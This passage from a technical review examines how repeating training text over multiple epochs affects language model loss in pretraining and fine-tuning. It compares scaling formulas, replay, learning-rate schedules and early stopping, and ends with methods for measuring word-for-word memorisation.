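| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The penalty formula gave the best model each time. In the last row, its advantage over effective data was 0.09 nats. Each entry is one run, but when the researchers repeated two of the 700-million-parameter runs, the perplexity changed by only 0.01 and 0.04. Between the two rows with 500 million unique tokens, the models chosen with the two older formulas got worse even though the compute doubled.

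P depends on how the model is trained. Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P from 0.023 to 0.007, or by about 70%. The higher value also made single-epoch models worse, so it helps only when there is a lot of repetition. Changing the corpus from FineWeb to its educational subset changed P by only 5%.

### The value of one more epoch

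Both approaches so far depend on fitting a formula and reading the value of repeated text from it. Chai and Xiong instead measured it against runs on fresh text. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, for between 1 and 16 epochs. For each size they also had a series of single-epoch runs, so they could look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. They call this amount U_eq, and define the value of a repeated token as

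η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

In one of their runs, two epochs over 25 billion tokens reached the loss they would expect from 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second epoch was therefore worth 21.2 billion tokens out of a possible 25 billion, so η was 0.85. The uncertainty can be large because the loss hardly changes with more text at this point. An error of 0.002 bits per byte in that run's loss could put η anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

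Across the main set of runs, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs were worth less, especially when there were few training tokens per parameter. With 5 tokens per parameter, the average value fell to zero or below by the eighth epoch, while with 300 it was still about 0.65.

The number of epochs at which the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one was about

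R_half = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives four epochs at 5 training tokens per parameter, between five and six at 20, and between ten and eleven at 300. N leaves out the embeddings here, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. Since D is R × U, the formula can also be rearranged for a researcher who knows the size of the sample:

R_half = 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32

The effective-data formula is much more optimistic, with the value of repeated text falling to half only after about 25 epochs, whatever the model or sample. Part of the difference probably comes from the training settings, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. They also point out that calculating a token's value from a fitted loss formula magnifies small errors in the fit.

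For the excess loss, they found a simple relationship:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

This N includes the embeddings. z is the same combination Lovelace and colleagues use in their penalty. Two groups with different corpora, optimisers and model designs thus found that the harm from repeating data depends mainly on the number of extra epochs and parameters per unique token.

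Take a model with 124 million parameters and train it from scratch for four epochs:

| Unique tokens | z | Excess loss, bits per byte | Approximate nats per token | Epochs to half value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 1.49 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 1B | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 8 |

The conversion to nats uses the token length for OpenWebText2, and the last column uses GPT-2 Small's 85 million non-embedding parameters. With 250 million unique tokens, the excess loss is about as large as the improvement Baroni and colleagues got from fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText. With 1 billion, it is small enough to ignore for many purposes.

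The exact figures are uncertain. For the same two cases, the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues gives 0.034 and 0.009 nats, while their four-constant version gives only 0.011 and 0.003. The tokenizers differ, but not by enough to explain this. All three formulas agree much better on the effect of a larger sample, with four times as many unique tokens reducing the penalty from repetition by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

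Repeated text can fall to half value long before the loss starts to rise. In this example, with 250 million unique tokens, it reaches half value at about five epochs. The loss is lowest at around eight epochs according to a separate fit by Chai and Xiong, and at 13 to 15 according to Lovelace and colleagues. The point of lowest loss is the relevant one for a researcher with spare compute and no other text.

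### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some papers report that larger models can be trained for fewer epochs on the same text, and others report that model size makes little difference. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies held different things constant as they increased model size.

Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The larger models have more parameters per unique token, so z is higher for them. The table shows the change in held-out loss (in bits per byte) from the first epoch for the five largest models.

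| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs | Lowest loss at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127M | −0.046 | −0.074 | −0.088 | −0.091 | −0.087 | 15.3 epochs |
| 252M | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 | 7.9 |
| 511M | −0.067 | −0.101 | −0.102 | −0.070 | −0.009 | 5.8 |
| 1B | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 | 4.1 |
| 2B | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 | 3.6 |

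The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to 4 as models get larger. The second epoch helped every model, and the larger ones gained more from it than the smallest in the table. Training for too many epochs also did more harm to larger models. Sixteen epochs too many barely affected the 127-million-parameter model but ruined the largest one. The three models too small for the table, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs.

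Xue, Fu and colleagues also kept the unique text fixed in *To Repeat or Not to Repeat* (2023). According to Chai and Xiong, that study found that larger versions of T5, an earlier family of language models, degraded more, which fits the table.

The trend almost vanishes if the sample grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, loss on web text was lowest at 3.7 to 4.4 epochs for all sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. So an epoch count from a small pilot model is a reasonable guide for a larger one only if the larger one gets proportionally more text.

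The choice of baseline also causes confusion. Muennighoff and colleagues compared four epochs with fresh text at about 20 training tokens per parameter, where z is about 0.6. Chai and Xiong's formula then gives an excess loss of only about 0.01 bits per byte, in line with the four-epoch rule. This is about 0.03 nats per token, roughly three times what Muennighoff and colleagues measured for their largest model, so the formula's constant may overstate the loss for models of that size. The table above instead uses one epoch over the same sample as the baseline. Eight epochs with the 2-billion-parameter model therefore look like an improvement, although four epochs would have been better and fresh text better still.

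Researchers also disagree about how to spend extra compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than model size, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken those constants from another group's runs, and the constants explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch runs, compared with 99% after refitting. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also favours larger models.

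That can't be the whole explanation, because Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and equal compute, a model with 6.34 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.67 billion trained for 7.1 epochs reached 2.376. But the two groups used very different amounts of compute relative to their text. Both of Muennighoff's models processed at least 20 training tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the test by Lovelace and colleagues processed only 0.7.

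Chai and Xiong's results fall in between. In the range they studied, it was best to increase model size and epochs together, up to five or six epochs. Small departures from the best balance raised loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. The dispute has limited relevance for fine-tuning, since the choice of pretrained model usually fixes the model size before the researcher draws a sample. The relevant finding is that larger models allow fewer epochs on the same sample.

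### When only part of the text repeats

The formulas above assume that every passage repeats equally often. Duplicates in the corpus can break that assumption.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that repeating only 0.1% of the training data 100 times made the model significantly worse, as Muennighoff and colleagues report. That result led some researchers to advise against any repetition. But it comes from repeating a small part of the text very often, so it provides little evidence about the effect of four even passes over a whole sample.

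Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, examined the same problem with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They took 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and filled the other 10% with copies from a small pool, whose size they varied. The smaller the pool, the more copies of each document they needed to fill the 10%, from a few to thousands.

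Repetition did the most damage at intermediate pool sizes. The worst pool for the 344-million-parameter model was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times, and for the smallest model it was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. A likely explanation is that a few copies of many documents are still almost as useful as fresh text, and a tiny pool is easy to memorise, but memorising an intermediate pool interferes with learning from the rest of the data. A simple linear regression with duplicated examples shows the same peak, so the effect is not limited to language models.

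At the worst point, the held-out loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. These increases are small, but the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a run on fresh text with 67% of the compute. If the repeated tenth of the tokens had only been useless, the model would have matched a run with about 90% of the compute, so repetition also made the rest of the training less effective. The 67% figure is approximate because it relies on a curve fitted to only six runs.

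Chudnovsky and colleagues found that this waste of compute grew with model size, from 19% to 33%, at 20 training tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, Chai and Xiong found that partial repetition hurt larger models less. The two groups measured different things. Chudnovsky and colleagues used the worst number of copies for each model size and converted the loss into compute, which turns a small difference in loss into a large difference in compute. Chai and Xiong always took half of the training tokens from a pool repeated eight times and reported the difference in loss, which fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte on web text as models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

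Chai and Xiong also isolated the effect of concentrating repetition in a smaller pool of text. They compared runs in which half of the training tokens came from a pool repeated twice with runs in which a third came from a smaller pool repeated four times. Both had the same number of unique tokens and the same total number of repeats. Loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher in the more concentrated version, a small difference that appeared in all 18 comparisons. If some repetition is unavoidable, it is better to spread it over the whole sample.

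The order matters much more. Training on each part of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with ordinary epochs. Shuffling the parts differently within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. A data loader that reads every file four times before opening the next is therefore a serious mistake, even though it gives the correct value of R.

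The kind of text also matters. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. The loss improved on all seven through at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. More predictable text generally did worse with heavy repetition, so an epoch count that works for prose may be too high for code.

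### Larger samples can be repeated more

The effective-data formula uses the same R* for every sample, which implies that four epochs are as efficient for 1 million tokens as for 1 trillion. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) use a simple, exactly solvable problem to argue that this is wrong.

One study analyzed linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The model's error comes partly from too little training, which extra epochs reduce, and partly from noise in the finite sample, which repetition cannot remove. Extra epochs are almost as good as fresh data until the error from noise dominates. In the basic version of the problem, this happens once the number of epochs is large compared with the logarithm of the sample size. For data in which a few features are common and most are rare, as in language,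 the number of epochs at which this happens can grow faster, as a power of the sample size.

Yan and colleagues then trained a language model with 300 million parameters on samples of 200 million to 2 billion tokens, for 100 epochs each. They looked for the point where training on repeated text was worth only 75% as much as training on the same total number of fresh tokens. With 1 billion unique tokens, this happened after 5.2 epochs, when the average repeated token was worth 0.69 of a fresh one. Chai and Xiong used a quite different method and got a similar value, 0.72 after four epochs, with a model of similar size and the same number of unique tokens.

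In the fitted formula, ten times as much text raises the limit by only one or two epochs. The larger sample is still far more valuable because it contains more text.

The logarithm in the theory depends on a constant learning rate, which Yan and colleagues also used in their main language-model runs. Most training runs lower the rate towards the end, and for those the theory gives only an upper limit that does not depend on the sample size. Chai and Xiong did lower the learning rate, and they still found that a larger dataset allowed more useful repetition. Their 1-billion-parameter model did best after about four epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, but it was still improving after eight epochs on 4 billion.

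## How many epochs a pretrained model tolerates

The formulas for models trained from scratch are an unreliable guide to fine-tuning. For a model with 150 million parameters and 4 million unique tokens, the simple penalty formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicts the lowest held-out loss at two or three epochs. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a pretrained model of that size on that much text and could repeat it 64 times before the loss rose. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 25, although 4 million tokens is also far below the range of samples used to fit the formula. The formula was close for 1 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, where it gives about four epochs and Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found that the loss began to rise after roughly five.

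A pretrained model starts closer to a good solution than a model trained from scratch, so it has less to gain from the sample and may stop learning anything useful from it sooner. But fine-tuning uses a much lower learning rate, so each update changes the parameters less and the damage from repetition builds up more slowly. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the sample adds to the text the model has already trained on. If the sample is similar to that text, extra epochs can't achieve much.

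### The U-shaped curve

Bethune and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained GPT-2-style models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of general web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 domains from the Pile, using samples of 0.3, 0.9, 3, 9 and 30 million unique tokens. In most runs, between 0.1% and 5% of the training text was fresh text from the pretraining corpus, a technique called replay.

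Each run lasted 12,000 steps. In every configuration, the held-out loss on the target domain fell as the model adapted to the domain, then rose as the model overfitted its training sample. Bethune and colleagues took their results from the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which is the best one for predicting new text from the domain. It may not be the best for other purposes, since memorisation can begin earlier and task scores can keep improving later.

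In one run, the loss reached its minimum after about 1,800 steps, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 59 million training tokens in total. That would be about two epochs for a sample of 30 million tokens, 20 for 3 million and almost 200 for 300,000. These figures apply one run's step count to every sample size, but larger samples took more steps to reach the minimum.

The length of the runs also limits how late the lowest loss could have come. At 32 sequences per step, 12,000 steps come to 393 million tokens, or 13 epochs over the largest sample, which has 30 million tokens. The loss on that sample started rising before the run ended, so its lowest point must have come before the thirteenth epoch. For 300,000 tokens, the same limit is 1,300 epochs, which is too high to be useful.

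### Why ordinary web text is a special case

Bethune and colleagues fitted the product law L = E + A/(N^α × U^β) at the bottom of the U-shaped curve, so it can be used to compare samples after each has had its best number of epochs. The next table applies their constants to the model with 334 million parameters.

| Domain | β | Loss with 3M tokens | Loss with 30M tokens | Improvement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
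| OpenWebText2 | 0.01 | 2.70 | 2.66 | 0.04 |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.02 | 2.89 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 0.02 | 2.36 | 2.28 | 0.08 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.17 | 2.30 | 1.91 | 0.39 |

Increasing the OpenWebText2 data tenfold, from 3 million to 30 million tokens, lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats. The model had already trained on 33 billion tokens of general web text, and 30 million is about 0.1% of that. The same increase in parliamentary proceedings lowers the loss by ten times that amount. DM Mathematics has the highest β, but its loss falls only modestly because the text is so predictable that 3 million tokens already bring the loss within 0.3 nats of the floor.

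The figure for OpenWebText2 is rough because Bethune and colleagues round β to two decimals. A published 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which alone puts the improvement anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.06 nats. The constants apply only when N is in parameters and U is in single tokens. With U in thousands of tokens, the law would give a loss of 5.0 on the parliamentary text instead of 2.3.

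For ordinary text, a larger model helps far more than a larger sample. According to the law, moving from 334 million to 1.27 billion parameters with 3 million tokens of OpenWebText2 lowers the loss by about 0.30 nats. Some of that reduction comes from the larger model's pretraining on three times as much text. On DM Mathematics, the same change of model lowers the loss by only 0.02 nats, much less than the larger sample does.

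Bethune and colleagues also tested how well the law extrapolates. They fitted its constants to models of up to 334 million parameters and samples of up to 3 million tokens, then used them to predict the losses of the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error was 2%. At a loss of 2.7, that is about 0.05 nats, more than the loss falls when the OpenWebText2 sample is made ten times larger. The law is therefore accurate enough to show that a legal or parliamentary sample is worth enlarging, but not to choose between two sizes of web sample.

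### Forgetting and 1% replay

Bethune and colleagues fitted a second law to the loss on the pretraining text, also at the bottom of the U:

pretraining loss = loss before fine-tuning + A × U^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here p is the share of replay in the training text, and the constants differ from those in the first law. Forgetting increases with sample size, because the model trains longer before reaching the bottom of the U-shaped curve, and decreases with model size. In the formula, replay has the same effect as extra parameters. For DM Mathematics, B is 9,135, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text more closely, B is 287, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model about four times larger.

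For the 334-million-parameter model and 30 million tokens of DM Mathematics, the law predicts a rise in pretraining loss of about 0.43 nats without replay and 0.07 with 1% replay. For OpenWebText2, replay reduces the predicted rise from 0.11 to 0.07. The remaining rise is almost all E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in most domains. Replay cannot remove E, which would be there even if the model trained only on its pretraining text. E comes from the constant learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undoes part of the final improvement. Heimersheim's control run at a constant rate showed a rise of about the same size on the Pile, and the rise disappeared when he let the rate decay.

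Replay at 1% takes very little text. The run that reached its lowest loss after 1,800 steps had used about 600,000 tokens of replay by that point. But these tokens should be new. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens, long runs had to repeat them many times, and the model overfitted the replay text as well.

At these low shares, replay usually made little difference to the lowest loss on the target domain, though the model took more steps to reach it. Small samples were the exception. With 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, a little replay also lowered the target loss, most clearly for the small models, but too much raised it again.

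### 64 epochs over 4 million tokens

Kotha and Liang studied the case where the target text is very scarce. They pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on C4 and fine-tuned it on 4 million tokens of FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (computer code) or Flan (instructions with answers). Pretraining and fine-tuning had separate cosine schedules and together used about 4 billion tokens. All three samples could be repeated up to 64 times before the held-out loss rose.

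The limit was 32 epochs when a single learning-rate schedule covered all of training and the target text came at the end. It was the same when the target text was mixed evenly into the whole run.

Training for 64 epochs is less extreme than it sounds here, because it took only 64 parameter updates. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, which was enough to cover the whole sample in one update. With the batches of 32 shorter sequences used in the run by Bethune and colleagues, the same 64 epochs would have taken about 7,800 updates. An epoch count is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the learning rate.

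Baek and colleagues got a different result from mixing. Their 1-billion-parameter model could repeat 300 million tokens of specialised text far more often during pretraining than during fine-tuning. When music notation made up 10% of the pretraining text, overfitting began after around 70 billion total training tokens, or 23 epochs of the music notation, compared with about five epochs in fine-tuning. They suggest that the general text in every batch keeps the model from memorising the specialised text. In Kotha and Liang's mixing runs, the target text made up as much as half of all training tokens, leaving less general text to prevent memorisation. Their fine-tuning runs also had very few updates, which probably explains why fine-tuning seemed to tolerate more epochs in their study than in Baek and colleagues'.

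### Replay can improve the target loss

Kotha and Liang then replaced between a quarter and seven eighths of the fine-tuning steps with steps on fresh C4 text, and shortened pretraining to keep the total amount of training the same. The model's loss on held-out target text fell, even though it trained on the same target tokens as before.

The gain from replay is expressed as data efficiency, the factor by which the target sample would have to grow for training without replay to reach the same loss. This factor was estimated by fitting a curve to the losses of reference models trained on 4 to 64 million target tokens.

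| Target text | Replay in separate fine-tuning | Replay at the end of a single run | Replay, and some target text earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

With separate fine-tuning, the best amount of replay therefore made 4 million tokens of Flan worth about 7.5 million. (One of the paper's captions lists the highest figures under FineMath, but the table here follows the main text.) StarCoder gained the least and did best with less replay than the other two. C4 contains almost no code, so replaying general text may help less with code.

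The last two columns compare replay with a single run without it. That run was already better than separate fine-tuning, by a factor of 2.8 for Flan, 6.4 for FineMath and 9.9 for StarCoder, probably because it did not reset the optimiser (the part of the training program that keeps a running record of past updates) or raise the learning rate a second time. Kotha and Liang therefore advise fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the final learning-rate decay of pretraining, if the developer has released one.

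They also tried replay on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model from Meta. Meta has not published the model's pretraining text, so they used similar public text instead. The first task was web navigation, with a limited set of human demonstrations. The fine-tuned model scored 32.9% without replay, and adding general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. The second task was Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl. With a sample of 200 million tokens, replay improved accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning by up to 2%. The effect of replay on the Basque loss shrank as the sample grew.

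Replay helps even though the replayed text is less relevant, and there are two possible explanations. First, the loss may spike during the first few updates of fine-tuning. Replay makes the change of text less abrupt and gives the model more updates in which to recover. Second, the model may overfit to a few noisy examples without replay. Kotha and Liang illustrate this with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. With fewer fine-tuning examples than dimensions, the model fit the noise and did worse than random guessing, and replay greatly reduced the error.

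In the regression, a penalty on large parameters worked even better. Weight decay, the closest equivalent for a language model, made little difference in the experiments. This is some evidence against the second explanation, or at least shows that weight decay is a poor substitute for replay. The benefit of replay was fairly constant for models of up to 1.9 billion parameters.

Bethune and colleagues used 1% replay to protect the model's original abilities, while Kotha and Liang needed far more to improve results on the target. Baek and colleagues tried 10% and 20% on music notation. The 10% share lowered the best loss, and more replay slowed overfitting. A replay share of p multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − p). The increase is negligible at 1%, but the run is twice as long at 50% and eight times as long at 87.5%. Only the target tokens count towards the epochs, so R = (1 − p) × D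 / U.

### What changes the number of epochs

The lowest epoch counts come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. For every task, held-out loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose steadily until the eighth. *PLLuM* (2025) limited instruction tuning of its Polish models to two or three epochs, after scores for word overlap with reference answers collapsed in the fourth and fifth.

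| Source | Model | Sample | Lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotha and Liang | 150M | 4M tokens | at up to 64 epochs |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41M to 1.27B | 30M tokens | before 13 epochs, at 32 sequences per step |
| Baek and colleagues | 1B | 300M tokens | at about 5 epochs |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 1.7B and 8B | 5,000 to 15,000 examples | at about 2 epochs |

The studies in this table differ in almost everything, so they don't show that larger models or larger samples always allow fewer epochs. For example, on one task O'Neill and colleagues used batches of eight examples, so two epochs took 1,250 updates, compared with 64 for Kotha and Liang.

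**Learning rate.** With a lower rate, the model needs more epochs to reach the bottom of the U. Bethune and colleagues warn that the model may not get there in a reasonable time if the rate is too low, and that it loses much of what it learned in pretraining if the rate is too high. They chose a thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate, which is 3.3 × 10^−5 for their three smaller models and 10^−5 for the two larger ones. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues found 3 × 10^−5 best for most models, and Kotha and Liang used 10^−5 for Basque. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, worked best at about 10^−3.

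The learning-rate schedule also affects how many repeats a model tolerates. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a mixture of fresh web text and a repeated specialised source. The loss began to rise after fewer repeats when the learning rate started to decay earlier, and a constant rate allowed the most repeats. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the rate is low. The only direct comparison in fine-tuning is one pair of eight-epoch runs by O'Neill and colleagues. The losses were almost the same, at 0.13 with a constant rate and 0.14 with decay, but the constant rate did more harm to the model's general ability to follow instructions. Its accuracy on a standard test was 15%, compared with 39% with decay.

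**Model size.** When models train from scratch on the same text, larger ones overfit after fewer epochs. It is unclear whether this holds for fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues believe larger models memorise a small sample more readily, but they infer this from the growing benefit of adding the specialised text to pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues instead saw a 1.7-billion-parameter model overfit more than the 8-billion-parameter ones on the same 5,000 examples.

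Even when models are trained from scratch, the effect of model size on the best number of repeats depends on the set-up. Li and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the best number rose slightly with size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number also changed with size when models were trained on a fixed target corpus of 100 million tokens mixed with general text. At 520 million parameters, eight passes over a collection of mathematical text gave a lower loss than four or sixteen. Fine-tuning runs are short enough that a researcher can usually test the actual model instead of predicting the best number from its size.

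More text lowers the loss but barely changes the best number of epochs, at least over a modest range. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of examples to 15,000, four epochs were still worse than one or two. In the mixtures used by Li and colleagues, four times as much unique text left the best number almost unchanged. This fits the finding by Bethune and colleagues that larger samples take more steps to reach the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve. With more text, a run will probably need more steps but roughly the same number of epochs.

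**Kind of text.** A sample that is far from the pretraining text leaves the model more to learn, so the first few epochs bring a larger improvement, but the turning point doesn't necessarily come later. Li and colleagues found the lowest loss at five or six repeats for mathematics and three or four for medical text, and the best number of repeats was higher for sources with a lower loss. Chai and Xiong found nearly the reverse, with heavy repetition doing the most harm on predictable text such as code. Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time, while Li and colleagues mixed each source with web text and stopped at seven repeats. Both results come from models trained from scratch, so neither is a good reason to set a different limit for a particular domain without testing it.

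### Stopping a long run early

Researchers usually choose the number of epochs by early stopping. They train for longer than necessary, measure the held-out loss at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This can select the wrong number of epochs when the learning rate decays during training.

Suppose a researcher plans eight epochs with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave. After two epochs the rate is still at 85% of its peak, whereas in a run planned for two epochs it would have reached zero. A high rate makes the parameters jump around between updates, and lowering it lets them settle, which reduces the loss quickly. The two-epoch checkpoint from the eight-epoch run has not yet had this improvement.

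In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 and 300 million parameters from scratch and tuned a separate run with a cosine learning-rate schedule for each of several training lengths. Checkpoints taken partway through the longest run were clearly worse than runs planned to end at those points.

The distortion also affects when the loss starts to rise. In a long run, the falling learning rate lowers the loss while repetition begins to raise it, which can hide the effect of repetition for a while. The lowest loss may then come after more epochs than would be best for a run planned to be short. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by training separately for one, two, four and eight epochs, with a full learning-rate schedule each time. Bethune and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so it was the same at every checkpoint.

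A solution that takes less compute is to keep the learning rate constant and add the decay afterwards. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for a family of Japanese models. Whenever the developers needed a finished model, they copied the current checkpoint and lowered the rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continued unchanged. In a test over 100,000 steps, a 20,000-step decay gave a lower loss than a cosine schedule. Kotha and Liang got the best results by decaying over the last 10% of training. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar final losses for cosine schedules and schedules with a constant phase in 405-million-parameter models. These results come from pretraining or, for Kotha and Liang, from a single run that ended on the target text.

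### One pilot run

A pilot run needs an epoch limit high enough to include the turning point in the loss. Ten epochs is a sensible first choice for tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of plain text, and four should be enough for question-and-answer examples. A sample of only a few million tokens may need dozens of epochs if the batches are large. The limit doesn't have to be exact, because a run with a constant learning rate can continue if the loss is still falling.

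With batches like Heimersheim's, one epoch over a sample of 50 million tokens is about 100 steps, and ten epochs of training GPT-2 Small would take around two hours on one GPU. The researcher warms up the learning rate, then holds it constant, and measures the loss on the same 2,000 held-out documents about four times per epoch, saving a checkpoint each time. The pilot can stop once the loss is 0.01 nats above its lowest point and still rising. A difference of that size between two checkpoints of the same run is well beyond the sampling error.

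If the held-out loss was lowest at six epochs, the researcher can go back to the checkpoints at three, four and a half, and six epochs, and train each for about another half epoch while lowering the learning rate to zero. The earlier checkpoints are included because the decay may make overfitting start sooner. The three branches add about one and a half epochs of training in total, and the one with the lowest held-out loss needs no further training.

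Meterez and colleagues avoided branches by keeping a running average of the parameters during a run at a constant learning rate. The averaged model came close to a separately tuned cosine run at almost every length. They tested this in pretraining, so anyone who uses it for fine-tuning should compare at least one averaged checkpoint with one produced by decaying the learning rate.

For ordinary web text, the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve is probably wide and shallow. If the branches from three and six epochs differ by less than 0.01 nats, the shorter run is the better choice, because loss on the pretraining text keeps rising with each epoch.

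## When repeated text is memorised, and how to measure it

A model with the lowest possible held-out loss may still reproduce parts of its training sample word for word, so a researcher who cares about memorisation has to test for it separately.

### How memorisation builds up

Small gains in the probability of each token compound over a passage. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of generating 50 correct tokens in a row from 0.5% to 61%. Memorisation can therefore seem to appear suddenly from one epoch to the next, even though the probabilities have been rising all along.

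Training on a passage raises its probability, but training on other text changes the same parameters and can lower it again. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured both effects in Pythia, a family of models trained from scratch on the Pile, with public checkpoints and training data. They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into contributions from every sequence in the batch and from weight decay:

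contribution = −(sensitivity of the passage's loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the passage's loss changes when the parameters change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers that loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if the update leaves the loss unchanged, and negative if the update raises it.

The main analysis used the 1-billion-parameter model and four groups of 32 passages. The model had memorised the passages in two groups, one with passages that occurred more than five times in the training text and one with passages that occurred at most five times. The other two groups were controls, split the same way, with passages the model had not memorised. For most of training, a passage's alignment with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for the rare memorised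 ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

Updates from other text, along with weight decay, also made the model keep forgetting the frequent passages, so it needed further copies to relearn them. The rare memorised passages were hardly affected, which would explain how they survived with so few copies. Most of the learning and erasure took place in the lower layers, and the erasure was weaker in larger models. These figures are approximate because Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimiser's state. But when Eichin and colleagues set a tiny share of the most influential parameters to zero, the model could no longer reproduce the memorised passages, and its loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1.

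*Hubble* (2025) describes a similar rise and decay in models trained from scratch on text with planted passages. Memorisation of passages planted 256 times rose as training continued to repeat them, peaked after the last copy and then declined. Models that trained on the planted text late remembered more of it at the end than models that trained on it early. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some emails a model had forgotten became extractable again after it trained on other text that shared runs of tokens with them.

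In fine-tuning, each passage appears once per epoch, so it returns sooner in a smaller sample. With update steps of about half a million tokens, as in Heimersheim's runs, a passage returns after about 8 updates in a 4-million-token sample and after about 100 in a 50-million-token sample. The smaller sample leaves less time for other text to erase the model's memory of the passage, so the same number of epochs probably causes more memorisation.

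### Testing for word-for-word copies

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, used the standard extraction test on fine-tuned models. It has four steps:

1. Take a passage from the training sample and give the model its first 50 tokens.
2. Let the model generate 50 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
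3. Count the passage as memorised if all 50 tokens match the original.
4. Repeat the test on the original pretrained model, and leave out any passage that it already completes correctly.

The last step matters for web text, since the pretrained model may already know famous speeches, software licences and Bible verses.

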